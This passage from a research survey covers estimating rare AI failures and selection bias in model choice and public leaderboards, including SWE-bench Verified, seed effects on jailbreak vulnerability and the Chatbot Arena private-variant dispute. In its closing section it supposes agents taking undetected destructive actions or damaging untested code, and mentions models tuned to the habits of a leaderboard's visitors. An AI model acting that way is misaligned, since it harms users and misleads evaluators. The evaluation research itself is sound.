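In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs no second source. It pauses unfinished answers at intervals, copies those that seem likely to end in a failure, and drops some of the others, adjusting each answer's weight so that the final estimate stays unbiased. They describe such work on language models as still at an early stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that the ranking of methods depends on how one counts the computation each one uses, and suggests that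 a method that overestimates the failure rate may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risk. Such a method is safer for approving a single model, but it can still make a comparison misleading if it overestimates by more for some models than for others.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had already tested trained agents this way in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using simulated cars and a simulated human body that had to stand without falling. They trained a predictor on failures from earlier in training, when agents failed more often, and used it to find the starting conditions most likely to cause a failure. For the standing agents, the method found a failure after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. It assumes that finished agents fail in ways related to their earlier failures.

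Their results also show how much trained agents can differ in reliability. Among five driving agents, crashes ranged from about one in 200 episodes to one in 2,700. Among five standing agents, falls ranged from about one in 60,000 to one in 180,000. A 500-episode test would record no falls 99.2% of the time for the worst standing agent and 99.7% of the time for the best, so it could rarely tell them apart. Uesato and colleagues also describe how to use the predictor to pick the most reliable agent from a set. This is a separate question from how picking the agent with the best ordinary score affects reliability.

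### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

Importance sampling estimates how often the model fails on a given request. A deployed model will also receive requests that are riskier than any in the test, and Jones and colleagues try to forecast how risky the worst of them will be. They start with each test query's failure probability p, even if the query has never produced a failure. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the riskiest queries, they assume that the fraction S of queries with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

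ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set S to 1/D and solve for ψ to forecast the worst of D queries in deployment.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The value of −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so it shrinks by a factor of 1.5 for each tenfold increase in queries. For the worst of 100,000 queries, two more steps give 4.1, which means a failure probability of 1.7%. The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the riskiest query had a probability of three in 10,000 instead of one in 10,000, the same calculation would give 6.1%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this dependence, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which queries are in the test. The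 test may also be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

The main experiments used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low in 72%.

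The average forecast error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 to raise the average that high.

Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a similar forecast. They split their paraphrases at random and used 30% to accurately predict the worst failure rates among the other 70%. This was an easy test because paraphrases of the same request usually appeared in both sets, and the second set was little more than twice as large as the first.

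The method of Jones and colleagues did worse on a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

In their analysis, one part of the forecast error comes from chance variation in the highest test scores, which usually makes the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten points. A second part depends on the shape of the model's tail. If risk grows faster than the straight line as queries become rarer, the forecast will be too low. A third part arises when queries in actual use include a rare kind that the test lacks. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts,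 so a test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none. A line fitted to the other prompts gives little information about how the model will respond to those attacks.

### Choosing models by their forecasts

These forecasts could help a developer choose between candidates that all had no failures in testing. The rule of three gives them all the same upper bound on the failure rate, while a forecast can show that one came much closer to failing. But the lowest forecast among many is likely to be too low, for the same reason that the highest test score is likely to be too high.

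Suppose a developer forecasts the worst-case risk of several equally dangerous models and keeps the one with the lowest forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and 72% of forecasts are within a factor of ten, their standard deviation is about 0.93 powers of ten. If the errors are also independent, the lowest forecast will typically be too low by a factor of about 27 with ten models and about 210 with 100. Testing every model on the same queries should reduce this underestimate, because the models then share some of the error. The larger errors that Jones and colleagues found would increase it.

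A fresh set of queries of the same kind would remove only the part of this error due to luck. Selection may even favour models whose tails rise faster than the straight line, since they can have low forecasts but high true risk.

Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between AI models for generating attacks, not between models to deploy. They wanted to find the most effective attacks on a model within a fixed budget, and could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. In 223 comparisons, the forecasts identified the better generator 63% of the time, while always choosing the one that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This suggests that such forecasts can help when the options differ greatly but add little when they are close.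 These percentages don't measure how far off the forecast for the chosen generator was.

Training a model to make its failures easier to forecast can make it less safe. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a small language model so that a forecast of its worst failures, in this case revealing a secret password, would be accurate. In one run without safeguards, the model became more predictable by becoming more dangerous. The squared forecast error on new prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. When they let each score influence the training only if that would lower the score, the error fell by a factor of about 60 and the model also became much safer. Although this experiment involved training rather than selection, a developer who kept the candidate with the most accurate forecast could also end up with a more dangerous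 model.

### Models with similar scores and different failures

Selection can affect hidden failures only if the candidates differ in them. Studies show that models often do, even when they differ only in their random seed. The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. In an early large study, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

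Ordinary accuracy barely predicted which copies would do well on the altered images. The correlations were weak, and their 95% intervals all included zero. If accuracy on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best of 50 copies would be about 5.4 points above average, but a developer who chose by ordinary accuracy would gain hardly any of that. Nothing in the study suggests that the top scorer was more fragile than the rest. The failures came from a change of conditions and were common, with the classifiers getting four out of five pixelated images wrong.

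The largest recent comparison, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), tested 150 models. For each of 25 collections of training text, the researchers took models from three separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds. They then sampled 20 answers from every resulting model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get round safety training.

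Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to almost the same jailbreaks. Their rates of failing to refuse each prompt correlated at 0.984, after correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same text, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different text.

As in the earlier example with five risky candidates, a shared test protects the developer more when they all fail on the same tasks. Fine-tunes of one base model probably share more of their failures than models from separate pretraining runs do. A list of known failures is also less useful for a model from a new run. Of 91 ways of wording an attack, the most effective one stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs of models from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same text.

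The models also differed in how often jailbreaks worked on them overall. The training text accounted for 49% of that variance, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed for safety training for 19%. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections of text using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per collection. The models had only a billion parameters, and their failures were common, with jailbreaks working about 28% of the time after a correction based on human checks. The researchers didn't select any model by its score.

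Smaller studies of fine-tuning also found differences due to the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five versions for each combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, changing the seed moved a model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82. Three versions of a small Turkish model in *ufakzeka-1* (2026) scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness and had 46, 30 and 59 failures on a separate check. The most helpful version had the most failures, but that would happen a third of the time even if helpfulness and failures were unrelated.

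Some apparent differences between candidates come from the test itself. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the same four checkpoints twice on 200 prompts, with one answer per prompt. One trained checkpoint gave unsafe answers 3 percentage points more often than the baseline in the first test and 5.5 points less often in the second. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models can switch between refusing and complying when only the sampling changes, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. Taking three answers makes an ordinary benchmark more stable but does little to detect rare failures. A failure that happens once in 1,000 answers has a 0.3% chance of appearing among three.

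### The missing experiment

The closest thing to the full experiment is a computer simulation with much simpler models. *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (2026) chose among fitted prediction models by their error on a rare group of examples. In one setting, the group made up 0.5% of the data, and 2,206 of the 4,096 test sets, each with 128 examples, contained no examples from the group. This is close to the 53% that the formula for clean records predicts. For those test sets, the simulation chose by overall error instead.

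The missing examples affected the study's comparison of two ways of scaling the data, which it judges by their error on the rare group. In one case with a strong signal in that group, choosing models on 128 examples changed the difference between the two methods from −0.02 to +1.13, turning a near tie into a large disadvantage for one of them. The failures were larger errors on an uncommon type of input, and the simulation doesn't include candidates that score higher because they take risks.

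The same experiment on trained AI systems would take many runs but would be possible for moderately rare failures. Measuring a failure rate of one in 1,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 tasks per candidate, or 10 million runs for 100 candidates. Importance sampling would cut that to between 500,000 and a million runs if it helped as much as it did in the tests by Angell and colleagues. Researchers could then draw many 500-task selection tests from the stored results of ordinary runs and pick a winner each time. They could compare the winner's failure rate with its record on the test, to see whether the test understates its risk, and with the average rate of all the candidates, to see whether it is riskier than average. For failures that happen once in 100,000 tasks, the experiment would take about 100 times as many runs.

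## Evidence from public leaderboards

A public leaderboard ranks AI systems by their scores on a shared test, so anyone who adopts the top system is choosing the best of K candidates by observed performance. The top score therefore tends to be too high. Several 2019 studies suggested that heavy reuse of a test did little harm in practice. Recent audits are less reassuring, mainly because today's leaderboards use far fewer tasks and have many near-ties at the top.

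### The reassuring studies of 2019

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same few test sets for almost a decade, and many suspected that the best scores partly reflected quirks of those images. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two standard benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and rescored existing models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy dropped 11% to 14% on ImageNet and 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. The models kept almost the same order, and each point of accuracy gained on the old images went with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. The top models therefore lost the least accuracy, when they should have lost the most if their high scores had come from fitting the old images. It is more likely that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder.

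Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests. Contestants could check their progress on the public ranking throughout a contest, while a separate test, used only once, decided the final ranking. Their paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes this finding as a deep surprise, because thousands of teams may enter the same contest.

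Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offered the explanation that models make similar mistakes, which reduces the overestimate. On average, two of the 66 ImageNet models they studied were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* includes another explanation in its review of this work, which is that a test with many possible labels is harder to exploit through repeated use.

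The size of the test also helped. Mania and colleagues calculated that with ImageNet's 50,000 test images, about 257,000 models can be scored with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of its true value. The calculation assumes that the models are 75.6% accurate and were designed without using earlier test results.

Many current leaderboards have 500 tasks or fewer. At the same accuracy, a score has a standard deviation of 0.19 points on 50,000 images and 1.9 points on 500 tasks. With 100 equally good models and independent errors, the winner's score would be about 0.5 points too high on 50,000 images and 4.8 points too high on 500 tasks. The ImageNet comparison also covered models of very different quality, so its well-preserved order is weak evidence that the top model is really better than the runner-up.

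### Redrawing a benchmark's tasks

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Sikun Xu, Raphael Thomadsen and colleagues estimated how much the top score overstates the winning model's true performance on 14 recent benchmarks. They used a version of the bootstrap that redraws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. This method requires a table of results with one row per task and one column per leaderboard entry.

1. Draw m rows at random, putting each row back before the next draw. The audit sets m to n^0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. A drawn row includes every entry's result on that task, so the method preserves any tendency of entries to succeed or fail together.
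2. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the new leader's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its original score on all n tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and rescale the average:

correction = √(m/n) × average of (new leader's redrawn score − its original score).

This procedure treats the original table as the unlimited supply of tasks and the new leader's original score as its true score. The difference in step 3 is therefore an overestimate that the researchers can observe directly. A test of m tasks is noisier than one of n tasks, and the factor √(m/n) corrects for the extra noise.

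A full-size redraw would usually give too small a correction. Suppose two entries have the same true score, but one was lucky and leads by a point. The redraws come from the same results that gave it the lead, so it wins too many of them and the two entries look less evenly matched than they are. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, which makes the lead matter less. The same procedure gives a correction for second place, third place and so on.

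The redraws also show how uncertain the ranking is. For each entry, Xu and colleagues found the range of places that covers the middle 80% of its results. They put neighbouring entries in the same tier if their ranges all share at least one place. The table shows seven of the 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction (points) | Entries in top tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
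| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.54 | 3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

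Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeded one point on seven of them. Twelve benchmarks had more than one entry in the top tier. The number of tasks mattered more than the number of entries. The correction for the airline benchmark, which had seven entries and only 50 tasks, was almost six times as large as the correction for AlpacaEval 2, which had 208 entries and 805 tasks.

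### Record scores on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI system can fix real software problems from 12 code repositories. Each entry combines a language model with agent software. In the audit's February 2026 snapshot, two entries tied for first place, both using Claude 4.5 Opus but with different agent software. The 0.90-point correction in the table is the average of the 1.12-point correction for first place and the smaller one for second place. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of redraws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%.

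If the 13 entries in the top tier were equally good and had independent errors, the winner's score would be about three points too high. The estimated correction is much smaller, as expected when entries share tasks and models.

The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks, and seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. This comparison is only a rough guide to which records were real, because the previous record was also a winning score and probably included some luck. Small rises are doubtful even without this comparison. If two entries each solve about 79% of tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a lead of four tasks is weak evidence that the new entry is better.

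### How well the correction works

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, 200 times. They ranked the entries and calculated the correction on one half, then rescored the winner on the other. The correction reduced the size of the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73, averaged over the 14 benchmarks. These errors are larger than those on the full leaderboards because each half contains fewer tasks.

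The correction worked better on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the average error from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction tasks, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high, and the correction removed only 4.6 of those points. On the airline benchmark, which had just 25 tasks in each half, the correction was 1.6 points too large.

In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the winner's raw score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this error to 0.21 points, a full-size bootstrap to 0.46, and shrinkage with a prior fitted to all 173 entries to 1.10. Shrinkage probably removed so little because the many weak entries made the true scores look widely spread, so it hardly changed the leaders' scores. Even the best method reduced the typical error in a single winner's score only from 1.97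 to 1.55 points. A correction can remove the average effect of selection, but a particular winner may have been much luckier or less lucky than average.

The size of the correction also depends on m, and theory gives no exact rule for choosing m. The mathematical guarantee requires m/n to approach zero as the benchmark grows, but the audit's default m for SWE-bench Verified is 268, more than half of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Redrawing only 12 tasks would raise the first-place correction there from 1.12 points to 1.91. On every benchmark, the default gave the smallest correction of all the values of m tested in the audit. The default makes sense when one entry is clearly ahead, because a small m then makes the correction far too large. In a test with two models whose true scores were 50% and 60%, the real overestimate was 0.01 points, yet even the default subtracted 0.18.

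The tiers are less stable than the corrections. Requiring ranges that cover 99% of results instead of 80% expands the top tier on SWE-bench Verified from 13 entries to 29. Allowing for possible correlation between chance errors on tasks from the same repository shrinks it to four but barely changes the first-place correction.

Xu and colleagues list other limits. The method treats the published answers as fixed, so it leaves out variation between runs of the same system. It doesn't correct for systems that saw the tasks in training, entries that developers adjusted after seeing earlier scores, or developers who submit only their best results. The snapshots date from August 2024 to April 2026, so the corrections don't describe the current leaderboards.

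### How often the winner is really the best

A model with an inflated score can still be the best one. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, estimated how often the reported winner is truly the best model. It used data calibrated to six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, and repeatedly redrew the prompts. The rate ranged from 0% to 58%, depending on the task.

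The paper recommends publishing a set of plausible winners instead of a single winner. The set should contain the true best model at least 95% of the time. The paper builds it by comparing models on the same redrawn prompts and keeping every model that the data cannot rule out as the best. These sets contained 8 to 35 models.

Those low percentages matter less to someone who only wants a good model than to a company that advertises first place or a researcher who attributes a tiny lead to a new method. When many models are almost equally good, the top scorer will usually not be the best, but it may be only slightly worse. In the earlier example of two models half a point apart, the worse one wins 43% of the time, but someone who chooses it loses only half a point.

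### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into an Arena Score, using the Bradley–Terry model for paired comparisons. If two models have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the chance that the first beats the second is

1/(1 + 10^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/400)).

A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

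In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. They collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta before its Llama 4 release and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the site.

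In the paper's revised simulations, choosing the best of 20 variants raises the expected score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the revised version still gives about 100 points for ten variants. In a small experiment on the image leaderboard, the researchers also submitted the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

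LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The reply puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It argues that new votes after release drive the bias to zero, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. It also rejects the charge of favouritism, citing a testing policy public since March 2024 and nine Cohere models that LMArena had helped test before release. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, appears to belong to the same reply and makes the statistical argument in more detail. It argues that the bias must be tiny because each model has at least 3,000 votes and a company tests at most 50 variants. It also criticises the original simulation for mixing real differences between variants with luck.

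The square-root formula for the overestimate can test both positions. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate that an Arena Score based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard deviation of about 347/√n, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Multiplying by √(2 ln 50) gives an overestimate of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants. That approximation is too high. The exact expected maximum is 14.3 points, fairly close to LMArena's 11.

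The next table applies the exact formula to variants with 3,000 votes each. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. Singh and colleagues use a spread of 20 as an example.

| Variants tested | Spread of true scores | Winner's apparent lead over the average variant | Real part of the lead | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
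| 27 | 20 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 47.2 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

A gain of around 50 points is therefore possible only if the variants really differ, and in that case nine tenths of it is real improvement in winning votes. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a selection bias and point out that it doesn't vanish as votes accumulate. The part that remains is real improvement, so LMArena is right that it is not an error in the score.

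The 17-point gap between the two identical copies is consistent with ordinary noise. The published margins of about 21 points either way imply a standard deviation of about 11 points for each score, so two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average. Publishing the higher-scoring copy would overstate its score by about six points on average. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is about twice its standard error, so at least some of it is probably real.

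Whether new votes remove the bias, as LMArena claims, depends on how the site uses them. A score based only on votes cast after release would have no selection bias. If the site pools old and new votes, the bias shrinks gradually. An initial overestimate of 14.3 points after 3,000 votes would still be 8.6 points after 2,000 new votes, and 1.4 points after 27,000. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This warning is useful, but with pooled votes LMArena would remove it while more than half of the bias remained.

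An overestimate of 14 points raises a model's apparent chance of beating an equal rival by only two percentage points, but it can move the model up several places on a crowded leaderboard, as the four models between the identical copies show. A company that tests 27 variants may also overtake a rival that submitted only one, even if the rival's typical model is better. Users choosing between published models have no reason to object if the better variant is the one available to them, but Singh and colleagues warn that the site doesn't guarantee that the public can use the version on the leaderboard.

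New votes also can't show whether a model has adapted to the habits of the site's visitors. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed between 64% and 67%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it does, an adapted model would keep its advantage in new votes from the same kind of visitor.

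The researchers' main proposal was to publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. With all the scores, outsiders could estimate how much of a winner's lead was luck. Nobody outside the companies and LMArena can do that for Meta's 27 variants.

### Choices made before submission and failures outside the tasks

The private variants on Chatbot Arena became known because companies tested them on a public site. Most selection happens on a company's own computers, where outsiders can't see it. If a company submits only the best of 100 equally good checkpoints to SWE-bench Verified, its score may already be about 2.5 points too high, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.7. The bootstrap corrects for selection among the published entries, but it can't correct for the company's selection without data on the other 99 checkpoints.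 An audit of such a leaderboard could therefore report a small correction even though the top entry's score was badly inflated.

Redrawing tasks also can't produce a failure that never happened in the original results. If an agent took no destructive action in 500 tasks, it would take none in any redraw, so the bootstrap would put its rate of destructive actions at exactly zero, with no uncertainty. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6%. And redrawing can't reveal failures that occur only in situations no benchmark task contains, such as when the agent has access to a customer's live database.

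Even when a serious failure does occur, it may barely change the score. SWE-bench records only whether an entry fixed the problem, so an agent that fixed it but damaged something the tests don't check would get full marks. On Chatbot Arena, a disastrous answer loses one vote, just as a dull one does. If a model gave such an answer in one comparison in 1,000 and otherwise matched its rivals, its Arena Score would fall by about a third of a point, far less than the standard error of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.
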